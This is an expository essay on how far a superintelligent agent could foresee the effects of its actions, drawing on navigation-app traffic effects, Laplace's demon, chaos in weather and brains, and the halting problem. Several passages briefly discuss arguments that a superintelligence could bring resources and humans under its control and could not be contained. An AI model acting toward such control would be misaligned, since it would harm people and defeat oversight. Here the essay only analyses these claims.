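# Limits of foresight for a superintelligent agent

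## What would an agent have to know to foresee the effects of its actions?

Foresight here means an agent's ability to work out what its actions will do before it takes them. Every agent that pursues a goal needs some of it. Physicists and philosophers have long asked how much foresight any agent could have, and the question now also comes up in debates about superintelligence, meaning an agent far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks but still bound by the laws of physics. A more capable agent would make fewer of the errors that come from too little skill. Other errors would remain for any agent, because it would lack the information or time needed for a better forecast.

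### A navigation service and its side effects

A navigation service that recommends routes to a whole city is an example of an optimiser, an agent that chooses actions by how well it expects them to achieve a goal. Its actions are its recommendations, and its goal is roughly to give the driver who asks a short trip. When the highway is full and a side street is empty, the service can easily predict the effects of sending the first few drivers down the side street, because one more car there makes no difference to anybody else.

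When a navigation app sends thousands of drivers down the same side street, the street fills up. The Los Angeles Times' *California Commute* (2015) reported residents' complaints about apps such as Waze and Google Maps, which were steering Los Angeles commuters off the freeways and through residential districts. In 2017 navigation apps sent so many drivers through Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, that people could not get out of their driveways. *Human-AI Coevolution* (2023) uses this case to illustrate a feedback loop in which drivers' responses to earlier recommendations change the travel times that later recommendations are based on.

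*The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) estimates the effect on whole cities by simulating the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome. The share of cars following a service's advice was raised from zero to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The other cars took roughly the fastest route, with random deviations to represent drivers' imperfect knowledge. At full adoption, the number of road segments in use fell by 12 to 14% in Florence, 10 to 14% in Rome and 4 to 7% in Milan. In heavy traffic, carbon dioxide emissions per car fell at first as adoption rose. The benefit then faded for most services, including TomTom's eco-routing, which takes fuel use into account. In Rome, one service pushed emissions 9% above the level with no navigation, while some services in Milan kept reducing emissions up to full adoption. The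 simulated services based their advice on typical traffic. A live service would also respond to the jams it caused, which could make the results better or worse.

These results are systemic effects, which are consequences of an action that arise through the reactions and interactions of many parts of a system. No single recommendation produces them. Some of these reactions are deliberate. Leonia closed its streets to outside drivers (Rojc, 2018, *Flooded With Navigation App Users, a Town Closes Its Streets*), and a resident of Takoma Park, Maryland, submitted false reports to Waze to send the cars elsewhere (Brasuell, 2016, *Waze vs. Residential Neighborhoods*).

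The slowest effects are on where people live, and the evidence for them comes from other changes in transport. Baum-Snow (2007), in *Did Highways Cause Suburbanization?*, estimated that one new highway through an American central city cut the city's population by about 18%. Brown University (2006) noted in announcing the work that the law behind the highways had put national defence first. Ride-hailing seems to have had the opposite effect. Agarwal, Alok and colleagues (2024), in *Transportation Technology and Gentrification*, found that after Uber and Lyft arrived, urban house prices rose by 9% as younger and richer people moved in, while displacement of residents who did not own their homes rose by 11%. A service that makes driving less tiresome might spread a city out or draw people into it, and even a careful forecaster would have had trouble predicting which at its launch.

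The service's forecasts also get worse the further ahead they look. For a trip that starts now, it can use live traffic. For a trip next month, it has only the typical traffic for that hour and weekday, which anyone could get from historical records. The prediction horizon is the time beyond which a forecast is no better than a simple baseline like this one. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) puts the horizon for weather at about ten days, after which simulations of the atmosphere do worse than a guess from the local climate record. The horizon depends on what is being forecast, so it is easy to predict that a city will have a rush hour next year even though it is hard to predict which street will jam on a given morning.

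### Laplace's intellect

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace (1814) gave the best-known description of an agent with unlimited foresight. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, he imagined an intellect that knows every force in nature and the situation of everything that exists at one instant, and is vast enough to analyse these data. For such an intellect "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as clearly as the past. Later writers named it Laplace's demon.

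*Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) states what an agent would need to forecast a system correctly every time. If x₀ is the system's present state and φₜ is the function that maps any state to the state a time t later, a forecast is the calculation y = φₜ(x₀). The agent must know the true x₀ (observational omniscience) and the true φₜ (dynamical omniscience), and it must be able to calculate φₜ(x) for any state and any time, arbitrarily fast (computational omniscience).

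For the navigation service, x₀ would include the position of every car and the plans of every driver. The law φₜ would have to cover how drivers respond to delay, how a town council responds to angry residents, and how a family weighs a longer commute against a cheaper house. Nobody has written down such a law. If physics at the level of atoms supplies one, the service would need to know the state of every atom and have a computer powerful enough to calculate how those states change.

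Laplace did not expect anyone to meet these conditions. He wrote that the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from the intellect he described. *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026) calls the demon a straw man, since within two pages Laplace turns to his real subject, probability. He writes there that the path of a molecule of air is as regular as the orbit of a planet, and that the only difference lies in our ignorance. Probability is the tool for reasoning under that ignorance. On this reading, which the text supports, it is a mistake to cite the passage as a forecast of what sufficient intelligence will achieve.

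The intellect Laplace imagined observes the world without taking up room in it or acting on it, and nobody hears its forecasts. An agent that acts in the world faces a difficulty that no amount of data removes, because its forecasts and actions can change what it is trying to predict. When a navigation service announces that a road is clear, for example, drivers head for that road. The agent must also forecast its own later choices, which raises problems of self-reference even for a perfect calculator.

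### Forecasting events and ranking actions

Laplace had in mind a forecast of the one exact course that events will take, which is the most demanding kind. An agent unsure of the present state can start from a probability distribution over the states that fit its observations and use φₜ to carry the whole distribution forward. It can then forecast, for example, a 30% chance that a street will jam at half past eight. Such forecasts can be perfectly calibrated, meaning that over many mornings with a 30% forecast, the street jams on 30% of them.

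Frigg and colleagues show how much this depends on having the right law. In their story, the demon has two apprentices who can calculate without limit but have imprecise observations. The senior apprentice knows the true law, so although she cannot say exactly what will happen, her probabilities remain as informative as her data allow. The junior apprentice has a law that is very slightly wrong. In their example of a fish population in a pond, his law is off by at most 0.005 per weekly step on a scale from 0 to 1. The two apprentices' probability distributions still overlap fairly well after four weeks but hardly at all after eight, because small errors in such a system grow exponentially. Frigg and colleagues call the junior apprentice's forecasts "worse than useless" because he becomes confident of things that do not happen.

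A decision asks for less than either kind of forecast. Suppose an agent values each possible outcome o at u(o) and thinks that outcome has probability P(o | a) if it takes action a. The expected value of the action is

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) · u(o),

with the sum running over all outcomes. To choose well the agent has to know which action has the highest V. It does not have to know how high that V is, still less which outcome will occur. If a service expects one route to take 30 minutes and another 40, and an unforeseen rainstorm adds 15 minutes to both, both forecasts are wrong and the choice is still right.

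How much error a choice can bear is easy to work out. Let W(a) be the agent's estimate of V(a), and suppose no estimate is off by more than ε. The agent picks the action a with the highest estimate, while the truly best action is b. Then

V(a) ≥ W(a) − ε ≥ W(b) − ε ≥ V(b) − 2ε.

So the agent loses at most 2ε by its mistake, and if b leads every rival by more than 2ε, it makes no mistake. An error common to all the actions doesn't affect the choice, however large it is. If the agent has no idea how its options differ in the distant future, it assigns them all the same prospects there, and those terms cancel in the comparison. The prospects may in fact differ, but the agent has no information about which option has the better ones.

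Ranking options spares an agent most of Laplace's task, but the agent still has to predict how the world would differ under each option. Errors cancel out when they concern things the choice doesn't affect, such as the rain. Errors about systemic effects may not cancel, because those effects are consequences of the choice. If the service is deciding whether to send 40% or 80% of the city's drivers along its preferred roads, the resulting congestion is most of the difference between the two options, and an agent that ignores it may rank them in the wrong order.

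### Three meanings of "omniscient"

People who ask whether a superintelligence would be omniscient can mean different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omniscience* gives the standard definition in philosophy of religion, that an omniscient being knows every true proposition. There are purely logical reasons to doubt that any being could do this. The philosopher Patrick Grim argued that there is no set of all truths. If there were one, we could pick any truth in it, and for each subset of the set there would be a different truth stating whether the chosen truth belongs to that subset. There would then be at least as many truths as subsets, but Georg Cantor proved that a set always has more subsets than members. Alvin Plantinga replied that a being could know all truths without their forming a set, just as one can sensibly say that every proposition is true or false.

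Laplace's intellect can predict every event. Knowing every truth would give an agent the same ability only if there are already truths about everything that will happen. Some philosophers deny that there are such truths about free human actions, and so hold that even God's omniscience need not include knowledge of what people will freely do.

The third meaning is predicting better than everyone else at everything. The most careful version is in *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, a page on Arbital, a reference site to which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky contributed. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you in some domain if you cannot predict the direction of its errors there. It is instrumentally efficient relative to you if you cannot think of a strategy that would serve its goals better than the one it chose. A superintelligence need not know the number of hydrogen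 atoms in a star, but you should not expect to know that its estimate is 10% too high. It could use any reasoning you used to find the error, and would already have corrected it.

Efficiency in this sense is much weaker than Laplace's ideal, since an efficient agent can be badly wrong. But it is stronger than being the better forecaster, because someone who usually beats you at chess may still make blunders that you can see. A commenter on the Arbital page objects that arguments about dangerous AI seldom depend on such a strong property, because a system can be smarter than people in some ways and not in others. A reply grants that efficiency is "often overpowered as an assumption for the conclusion being offered". That seems right, so showing that no agent will be efficient at everything would not refute most of those arguments.

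Logical omniscience is another idealisation, often confused with these. A reasoner is logically omniscient if it believes everything that its beliefs together entail. Standard probability theory assumes this, because it requires a coherent reasoner to give every logical truth a probability of 1. No real reasoner is logically omniscient. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine the result of best play from every position. Yet Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, does not know everything that follows from them, as Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares point out in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe a better player as one who knows more of these consequences, so when such a player's move surprises you, you learn something about the game that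 you had not worked out.

Logical omniscience corresponds to the demon's unlimited computation but doesn't meet any of the demon's other requirements. A logically omniscient navigation service with only one blurred photograph of the city would draw every conclusion the photograph allows and still not know where the cars are. A service with perfect data and perfect knowledge of the relevant laws, but ordinary powers of reasoning, would have the information that determines tomorrow's traffic but be unable to work out the result, just as a beginner at chess knows the rules but can't work out perfect play.

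### Who says a superintelligence would be omniscient?

Heninger and Johnson question the assumption that a superintelligence's power will be "practically unbounded". They say this is "often implicitly assumed" but name no one who holds the view, which leaves open whether anyone does. For the sake of argument, they allow the superintelligence arbitrarily high cognitive ability within the laws of physics, which is a stronger notion than the usual one. This is sensible because any limit on such an agent also applies to less capable ones.

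The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) shaped much of the debate, defines the term by comparison with people. In Fitch's wording, put to him in the interview *Letter from Utopia*, a superintelligence is an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance. KIT's outline of his argument, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, includes the premise that an early superintelligence could "bring any resources on earth, including humans, under its control". The agent could have this power without foreseeing everything, provided it foresaw sufficiently more than its opponents.

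In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, also from the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that "more advanced" does not mean "omniscient", using the hydrogen atoms in the Sun as their example. Yudkowsky has come closer to Laplace elsewhere. A reader's comment at Understanding AI quotes him as saying in 2008 that a superintelligence with a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis". Even this claim is about finding laws from very little data, not about then predicting events.

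So none of these writers defends omniscience in either of the first two senses, and evidence against it refutes none of them. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* makes a more relevant objection, that Yudkowsky and Soares assume greater intelligence translates directly into "omnipotent control". They do say something close to this: the smarter an AI is, the easier it is to predict that it will reach whatever outcome it steers toward, just as one can predict that Stockfish will win without predicting its moves. But chess is an unusually easy case, because both players see the whole board and know the exact rules. Of the demon's three requirements, only computation is missing, and a stronger program has more of it. A navigation service also lacks knowledge of the state of the city and the laws of its inhabitants' behaviour, which greater intelligence does not supply as directly.

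## How quickly does chaos make the future unpredictable?

A real agent never measures the present exactly, so how far ahead it can predict depends on how quickly its measurement errors grow. In many systems they stay small. A clock that is a minute slow today but keeps good time will still be a minute slow next year. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, even though the system is deterministic. An agent that knows the system's laws perfectly and has unlimited computing power can therefore still fail to predict its later states.

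### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Jeffrey Heninger worked through a simple case for AI Impacts, the research group that published *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. A ball moves on a flat, frictionless table among three round disks of radius R. The disks stand at the corners of an equilateral triangle, with a gap of L between each pair. The ball travels in straight lines at constant speed and bounces off a disk at the angle at which it arrived.

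Suppose the ball approaches a disk along a line that misses the disk's centre by a distance b. It hits the disk at an angle θ from the head-on point, where b = R sin θ, and leaves at an angle of 2θ to its incoming path.

Now imagine a second ball on a parallel path, a tiny distance db to one side. Since db = R cos θ dθ, its point of impact differs in angle by dθ = db / (R cos θ), and the two balls leave the disk in directions that differ by 2dθ. They must travel at least a distance L to reach the next disk. By then the gap between them is at least

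2L dθ = 2L db / (R cos θ) ≥ (2L/R) db,

because cos θ is never more than 1. With disks of radius 2 cm set 5 cm apart, 2L/R is 5. Each bounce multiplies the gap by at least five, and N bounces multiply it by at least 5ᴺ.

An atom is about 10⁻¹⁰ m wide. If two balls start that far apart, twelve bounces multiply the gap by 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so when one ball hits a disk dead centre, the other misses it. An agent that knew a ball's position to within an atom's width could not predict where the ball would be after twelve bounces. It would probably lose track sooner, because the gap grows at least fivefold with each bounce and the calculation assumes perfect knowledge of the ball's speed and direction.

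The forecast also fails in quantum mechanics, which describes the ball as a wave packet, a small region in which a measurement might find it. The centre of the packet follows the ordinary path, but the packet widens at the same rate as the gap between the two balls. Within a bounce or two after the twelfth, it has spread over the whole table, and the theory then gives only probabilities for where the ball will be found.

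AI Impacts also argues that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out any starting precision finer than an atom. This overstates the principle for something as heavy as a pinball. A steel pinball weighs about 80 grams and, at a metre per second, takes a twentieth of a second to travel from one disk to the next. The quantum limit on predicting its position over that time is roughly √(ħt/m), where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, t the time and m the mass. This is about 10⁻¹⁷ m, ten million times smaller than an atom. An agent with that precision could predict about 22 bounces instead of twelve, so reducing the starting error ten-millionfold adds only ten bounces. Heat vibrations in the ball and the disks would spoil the forecast well before the 22nd bounce.

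### The horizon formula

The same reasoning applies to any chaotic system. The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average exponential rate at which nearby trajectories of a system separate. A small starting error δ₀ grows to about δ₀e^(λt) after a time t. If the agent can tolerate an error of up to Δ, its forecast is good until

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

For the pinball, λ is ln 5, or about 1.61 per bounce. With a tolerance of 2 cm and a starting error of 10⁻¹⁰ m, T is 11.9 bounces.

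The horizon grows only with the logarithm of the precision, so extra precision adds little time. A thousandfold gain in precision adds ln 1000 / ln 5, or about 4.3 bounces, whether the agent's starting error is a tenth of a millimetre or the width of an atom. Doubling the horizon from 12 bounces to 24 would require a starting error of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ m, which is below the quantum limit.

A more precise agent can still predict further ahead. Someone who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. To predict almost four times as many, an agent needs atomic precision, which is a million times finer. AI Impacts grants that a superintelligence with better cameras and more exact machining might beat people at predicting eight bounces ahead.

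The horizon also depends on λ, and chaos with a very small λ hardly matters in practice. Convection in the Earth's mantle may be chaotic, but AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) estimates that its Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is probably at least 100,000 years. Earthquakes are hard to predict for other reasons, including the difficulty of measuring conditions inside a fault.

### Lorenz's argument for a fixed limit

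If λ is constant, the formula sets no absolute limit, since an agent can always predict a little further ahead by measuring more accurately. The usual two-week limit for weather forecasts began as an estimate of this kind. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. At that rate an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks, and each halving of the starting error would extend the forecast by five days.

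The American meteorologist Edward Lorenz made a more pessimistic argument in 1969. Air moves in eddies of every size, from storm systems a thousand kilometres across down to small gusts, and the small ones turn over faster. An error in the smallest eddies quickly spoils the forecast of eddies twice their size. It then spreads to larger eddies, taking longer at each doubling, until it reaches the storm systems. Finer instruments confine the initial error to smaller eddies, but it grows faster there.

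A simple series shows why this can lead to a fixed limit. Let τ be the time an error takes to spoil the forecast of the largest eddies once it has spoiled the next size down. In the standard theory of turbulence, an eddy's turnover time is proportional to its size to the power 2/3, so each halving of size multiplies the time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. If the instruments can follow eddies through n halvings, the horizon is

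T = τ(1 + 2^(−2/3) + 2^(−4/3) + … + 2^(−2n/3)).

Halving the spacing between instruments three times extends the forecast to about 2.3τ. Ten halvings, which make the spacing about a thousand times smaller than the largest eddies, extend it to 2.69τ. Further halvings can never bring the total above τ / (1 − 2^(−2/3)), or about 2.7τ, so the first ten already provide more than 99% of the possible forecast time.

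Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, call this the "real" butterfly effect to distinguish it from ordinary chaos. In ordinary chaos, such as the pinball's, small errors grow at the same rate whatever their size, but in Lorenz's picture the smallest errors grow fastest, so there is no single λ to use in the horizon formula.

The argument depends on how fast small eddies are and how strongly they affect large ones. If eddies of every size turned over at the same pace, each term in the series would be τ, and every halving would add the same amount of time. Vonich and Hakim also cite Shen and colleagues, who argue that Lorenz's 1969 model is unsuited to estimating the limit. The model leaves out friction and the process by which storms outside the tropics draw energy from temperature differences, a problem Lorenz later acknowledged.

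More complete models still give limits of a few weeks. In the studies Vonich and Hakim review, cutting today's measurement errors tenfold would extend forecast skill in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. When simulations detailed enough to include individual storm clouds are run twice from almost identical states, the difference between the runs grows until it levels off after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

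### Where weather forecasting stands

In 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing operational machine-learning forecasts alongside those from its physics-based model. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, the new system's errors are 5 to 15% lower for most variables at ranges of up to 15 days. The system is also substantially better at predicting the tracks of tropical cyclones, though it tends to underestimate their strength. Even with this very different method, forecasts of rain and snow gain at most one extra day of warning.

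Whether simulations become useless after about ten days, as Heninger and Johnson claim, depends largely on how the forecaster uses them. Let r be the correlation between the predicted and actual departures from the seasonal average, and let σ² be the variance of the actual departures. If the predicted departures vary as much as the actual ones, the forecast has a mean squared error of 2(1 − r)σ². Always guessing the seasonal average gives an error of σ², so the raw simulation does worse once r drops below 0.5, as Heninger and Johnson describe. But the forecaster can still use the information in the simulation by multiplying every predicted departure by r. The error is then (1 − r²)σ², which is less than σ² as long as r is above zero.

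Ten days is therefore about right for a single raw simulation. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that Pangu-Weather, a leading machine-learning model, keeps r above 0.6, the usual threshold for a useful forecast, for 9.3 days. Averaging many simulations from slightly different starting states automatically shrinks the uncertain departures, and Vonich and Hakim cite a 2015 estimate that such ensembles have skill for up to about 23 days. That puts the prediction horizon for weather closer to three weeks than to ten days. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* is wrong to say that predicting the weather beyond ten days is impossible, although the two or three weeks that seem possible are still short.

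### A test of the two-week limit

Vonich and Hakim tested whether a better starting state could extend forecasts much further. They used GraphCast, a machine-learning model from Google DeepMind that predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses that output as its next input. They ran a forecast from a past date, compared it with the weather that followed, and calculated how to change the starting state to reduce the error. They repeated this many times over longer and longer forecast periods.

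They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. The altered starting states cut the error at ten days by 86% on average and by 77% in the worst case. For a subset of 61 starting times, they matched the weather over 32 days. Those runs stayed above the threshold for useful skill until day 27.5 and measurably better than chance until day 33. The alterations were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state, so the new starting states were plausible.

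Nobody could forecast this way, because finding the starting state requires knowing the outcome. Vonich and Hakim offered the result as proof that some starting states produce forecasts that stay accurate this long. They suggested that small-scale errors may affect the large scales only weakly, contrary to Lorenz's argument.

The altered starting states might be compensating for faults in GraphCast instead of correcting errors about the atmosphere. Each state has millions of adjustable numbers, although that is only about 1.6% as many as the 32-day record it has to match. To check, Vonich and Hakim ran Pangu-Weather, a model with a different design, from the same altered states. Its error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. So the alterations did correct some errors about the atmosphere, but much of the improvement was specific to GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use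 only part of the altered information, which may account for some of the difference.

Vonich and Hakim's later work strengthens the sceptic's case. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast's internal weights to fit each stretch of weather. This cut the error over ten days by 76%, almost the same as the 79% from altering the starting state, so a good fit does not show whether the starting state or the model was wrong. Next they accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The error reduction from changing the starting state alone then fell from 79% to 31% for GraphCast and rose from 14% to 21% for Pangu-Weather. Finally, they allowed a separate adjustment of the weights for each day, which cut GraphCast's error by 87% but made it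 more plausible that the model was just fitting the known answer. Vonich and Hakim now say they are uncertain whether their 30-day result is evidence of a longer limit, and for now it is weak evidence.

### Do machine-learning models miss the butterfly effect?

A model in which small errors don't grow quickly may be the wrong tool for testing Lorenz's argument. Tobias Selz and George Craig reported in 2023 that Pangu-Weather is such a model. When they made tiny changes to its starting state, the forecasts drifted apart slowly, at a rate that did not depend on the size of the change. In physics-based models, the smallest changes grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two.

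Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to coarse-graining, describing a system by a few large-scale quantities and ignoring the fine detail. The weather records used to train these models leave out the small, fast motions. They tested this explanation on a simplified system in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones, training twelve neural networks of the same design on different amounts of the data. Networks trained only on the slow variables at wide time intervals forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. In a network trained on the full data, errors grew rapidly, much as they do in the simplified system itself, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

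The versions of Pangu-Weather that step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours showed the same pattern. With one-hour steps, small errors grew much faster, and useful skill lasted 2 days instead of 9.3. The one-hour version also generated more small-scale variation than the weather records contain, so flaws in that version may explain some of its poor performance. The simplified system provides cleaner evidence because its networks differed only in their training data.

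Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that machine-learning models learn the average effect of small motions on large ones without reproducing the rapid error growth of the small motions. This improves the models' forecasts but makes them less useful for understanding the physics. Vonich and Hakim think the models may be missing little of importance, if small errors barely affect the large scales in the real atmosphere either.

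Tests of newer models that generate a range of possible forecasts have not settled the question. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) tested four such models on five days of weather in June 2021. In all four, errors spread from small scales to large ones as expected, but Chen and colleagues report that the models do not reproduce the rapid early growth at small scales well. At wavelengths of about 400 km, the evidence for this comes mostly from one model, NeuralGCM-ENS. At the first step, the forecasts within each of the other three models already differed as much as they could at that scale, so there was no early growth to observe.

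The exact limit on weather prediction is still uncertain. If Lorenz was right, a model in which errors don't grow quickly will make the atmosphere look predictable for longer than it is. But the physics-based simulations that support him also have faults, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn against assuming that the machine-learning models are wrong whenever the two disagree.

### What stays predictable

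Chaos makes a system's exact course unpredictable, but the statistics of its behaviour often remain predictable. Nobody can predict which of the three disks a pinball will hit on its thirtieth bounce. But over many launches that favour no disk, each disk will get about a third of the hits, because the table is symmetrical. Heninger and Johnson write that, for relatively simple chaotic systems, an agent can reliably predict such frequencies and generate examples of typical behaviour.

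Climate is the statistics of weather. A forecaster can say in January that Paris will be warmer in July, because the Earth's tilt and orbit determine the seasons, regardless of individual storms. A city's rush hour is predictable too, although AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) notes that traffic flow can vary chaotically.

Forecasters call the range from about two weeks to two months, between the daily forecast and the climate, the "predictability desert". Dong and Mengaldo (2026) argue in *S2S-JEPA* that ordinary machine-learning models do badly there because their training rewards them for predicting fine details that nobody can predict at that range. They trained a model to forecast only the slowly varying components. It roughly matched ECMWF's physics-based system overall and beat it on several measures in weeks five and six.

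*Long-Range Distillation* (2025) used an existing weather model to generate more than 10,000 years of artificial climate, then trained a second model on it to forecast weeks ahead in one step instead of hundreds. After adjustment to real conditions, the second model's skill was comparable to that of ECMWF's forecasts. On 4 December 2026, ECMWF announced experimental machine-learning forecasts up to six weeks ahead (*AIFS-SUBS*, 2026).

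A forecast that week six will be warmer than usual is compatible with everything Lorenz said, because it relies on parts of the system that change slowly. News coverage can make such work sound like a refutation of chaos. *New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast* (Paul, 2026) presented a new model as a challenge to 50 years of chaos theory, which it would be if it could predict which day in week six will bring a storm.

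Heninger and Johnson describe two ways that even the statistics of a chaotic system can become unpredictable. In non-stationary chaos, the statistics change unpredictably over time. In multistable chaos, the system can settle into any of several patterns of behaviour, depending on its starting state. An agent that cannot measure that state well enough will not know which set of statistics applies. Some regularities can still survive, such as how a turbulent fluid divides its energy among eddies of different sizes.

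Statistics can also shift because something outside the system changes, as when greenhouse gases warm the climate. An agent that understands the cause can predict such a shift, but one that has only learned the old frequencies may fail to. Hassanzadeh and colleagues mention simplified data-driven models that lacked some of a system's variables and failed to reproduce its response to an external change. They see this as a warning for machine-learning models of climate, most of which are trained on heavily coarse-grained data.

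### Is the brain chaotic?

The best evidence for chaos in the nervous system comes from single cells. In the 1950s Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley derived equations for the electrical activity of a squid's giant nerve fibre. *Chaos in Humans* explains that these equations allow steady, periodic or chaotic firing. Experiments show similar behaviour, although some used electrical or chemical stimulation unlike anything in a living animal. Other cells are chaotic in more natural conditions. One neuron in the spiny lobster operates near the boundary between periodic and chaotic firing and can switch between them.

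Connecting neurons can add chaos or remove it. In the inferior olive, a part of the guinea pig's brain, coupled cells are clearly chaotic, and an error doubles in about 5 to 10 milliseconds. In other networks, neurons that are chaotic on their own stop being chaotic once connected. Some small networks are multistable. They jump between two chaotic states with different statistics, which makes even frequencies hard to predict.

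Experiments on sense organs show that a network can easily move in and out of chaos. When researchers flashed a light at the retinas of salamander larvae and humans fewer than 9 times a second, the cells gave the same response to each flash. Above 9 flashes a second the response repeated only every second flash, above 12 only every fourth, and above 15 it became chaotic. In the part of a rabbit's brain that processes smell, neurons normally fire chaotically but switch to periodic firing when the rabbit encounters a smell it has learned.

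The evidence for chaos is much weaker for the whole brain. Electrodes on the scalp record millions of neurons at once, and researchers disagree about whether the normal signal is chaotic, because some kinds of noise produce the same signs. But the signal is plainly chaotic during an epileptic seizure, when an error doubles in 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Some parts of the nervous system are very regular. Nautilus' *Your Brain Is On the Brink of Chaos* (2014) makes the case for chaos but also describes the 40,000 neurons that control the heart, which run so steadily that a transplanted heart can beat for a decade or more without any signal from the recipient's brain.

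RIKEN's *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024) reports a computational study in which chaotic activity could help a brain work out probabilities. This would explain why evolution has kept chaotic activity, but a model of how brains might use chaos doesn't show how unpredictable people are.

*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos*, from AI Impacts, argues that where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy physically possible would stop matching the original within a second, because the Lyapunov time of chaotic neurons is typically less than that. But the horizon also depends on how small the copy's starting errors are compared with the errors the agent can tolerate. By the horizon formula, if they are a million times smaller, the copy lasts for about 20 doublings, which take only 0.1 to 0.2 seconds at the guinea pig's rate but 6 to 10 seconds at the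 rate of a human seizure. The horizon for detailed brain activity is therefore probably short, but the evidence doesn't support a limit of one second.

A person's behaviour can be predictable further ahead than the firing of her neurons. You can predict that a colleague will come to work tomorrow and answer to her own name, though nobody could predict the firing of a single cell in her brain that far ahead. AI Impacts accepts this and suggests several reasons. The parts of the brain that matter for a given habit may not be chaotic, or their chaos may have steady statistics. It also suggests that people can predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place, because their brains are alike.

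Chaos would make human behaviour unpredictable in principle only if tiny errors grew at every level, from molecules to cells to networks to choices. If the errors average out at any level, they do not affect the levels above it. AI Impacts thinks errors are likely to grow at every level in at least some part of the brain some of the time, but admits that this is hard to demonstrate. If it is right, some of what a person does would be impossible to predict, perhaps the exact words of a reply or a choice between two options she likes equally well. It is less clear how far this would protect people from manipulation, since influencing someone does not always require an exact forecast. An agent can still learn a person's habits and settled preferences from her repeated behaviour, without modelling her neurons.

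## Can more computing power replace observation and experiment?

Forecasts of chaotic systems fail because nobody can measure the present exactly. Computer programs avoid this problem because an agent can copy their code and input without error. It then knows the starting state and the laws perfectly, and only has to calculate the result. But for some questions about programs, no method of calculation works in every case, and for others the calculation takes too long to be useful.

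### The halting problem

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing proved, in essence, that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will finish or run forever.

Suppose a program H could take the text of any program p and an input x, always finish, and correctly return "halts" or "runs forever" for p run on x. We could then write a program D that takes the text of a program p and runs H(p, p). D loops forever if H returns "halts" and stops if H returns "runs forever". When D runs on its own text, it does the opposite of what H(D, D) returns. H is therefore wrong about D, so no such program H can exist.

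In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to nearly every question about what programs do. He proved that if some programs have a property of input-output behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. For example, an algorithm that could always tell whether a program prints the number 7 would solve the halting problem. To learn whether a program p halts on an input x, we could write a second program that runs p on x, discards any output from p, and then prints 7. The algorithm would then tell us whether the second program prints 7, which it does only if p halts on x.

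Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) used an argument of this kind in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* to conclude that no program can always decide correctly whether an AI system would harm people. This is true but weaker than it sounds, because the theorems cover all programs at once and set no limit on their running time.

Even if no single method can answer a question for all programs, the question may still be answerable for a particular program. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, finished determining which Turing machines with five rules halt when they start on a blank tape. A Turing machine is the simple idealised computer that Turing used in his proof. There are nearly 17 trillion such five-rule machines, and the longest-running one that halts stops after 47,176,870 steps. *With Fifth Busy Beaver, Researchers Approach Computation’s Limits*, in Quanta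 Magazine, describes this result.

The Collatz rule is a similar case. It takes a number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats. John Conway showed in 1972 that no algorithm can predict the behaviour of every rule in a broad family of such rules. But *Exploring Collatz Dynamics with Human-LLM Collaboration* (2026) points out that this does not show the Collatz rule's behaviour is undecidable, because the rule is one fixed member of the family.

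The halting problem is also solvable when there is a deadline. Running a program for a million steps shows whether it stops within a million steps, and a forecast to a given date is a question of this kind. Even without a deadline, the problem is solvable in principle for any real computer, because its memory is finite. A machine with N bits of memory has only 2ᴺ possible states, so after 2ᴺ steps it has either stopped or begun to repeat itself. But with just 300 bits, 2ᴺ is already greater than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and running the machine for that many steps would take too long.

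### How long a forecast takes

A forecast is useful only if it arrives before the event. Running a copy of a program to predict what it will do takes as long as the program itself, unless the agent has a faster computer or a shortcut.

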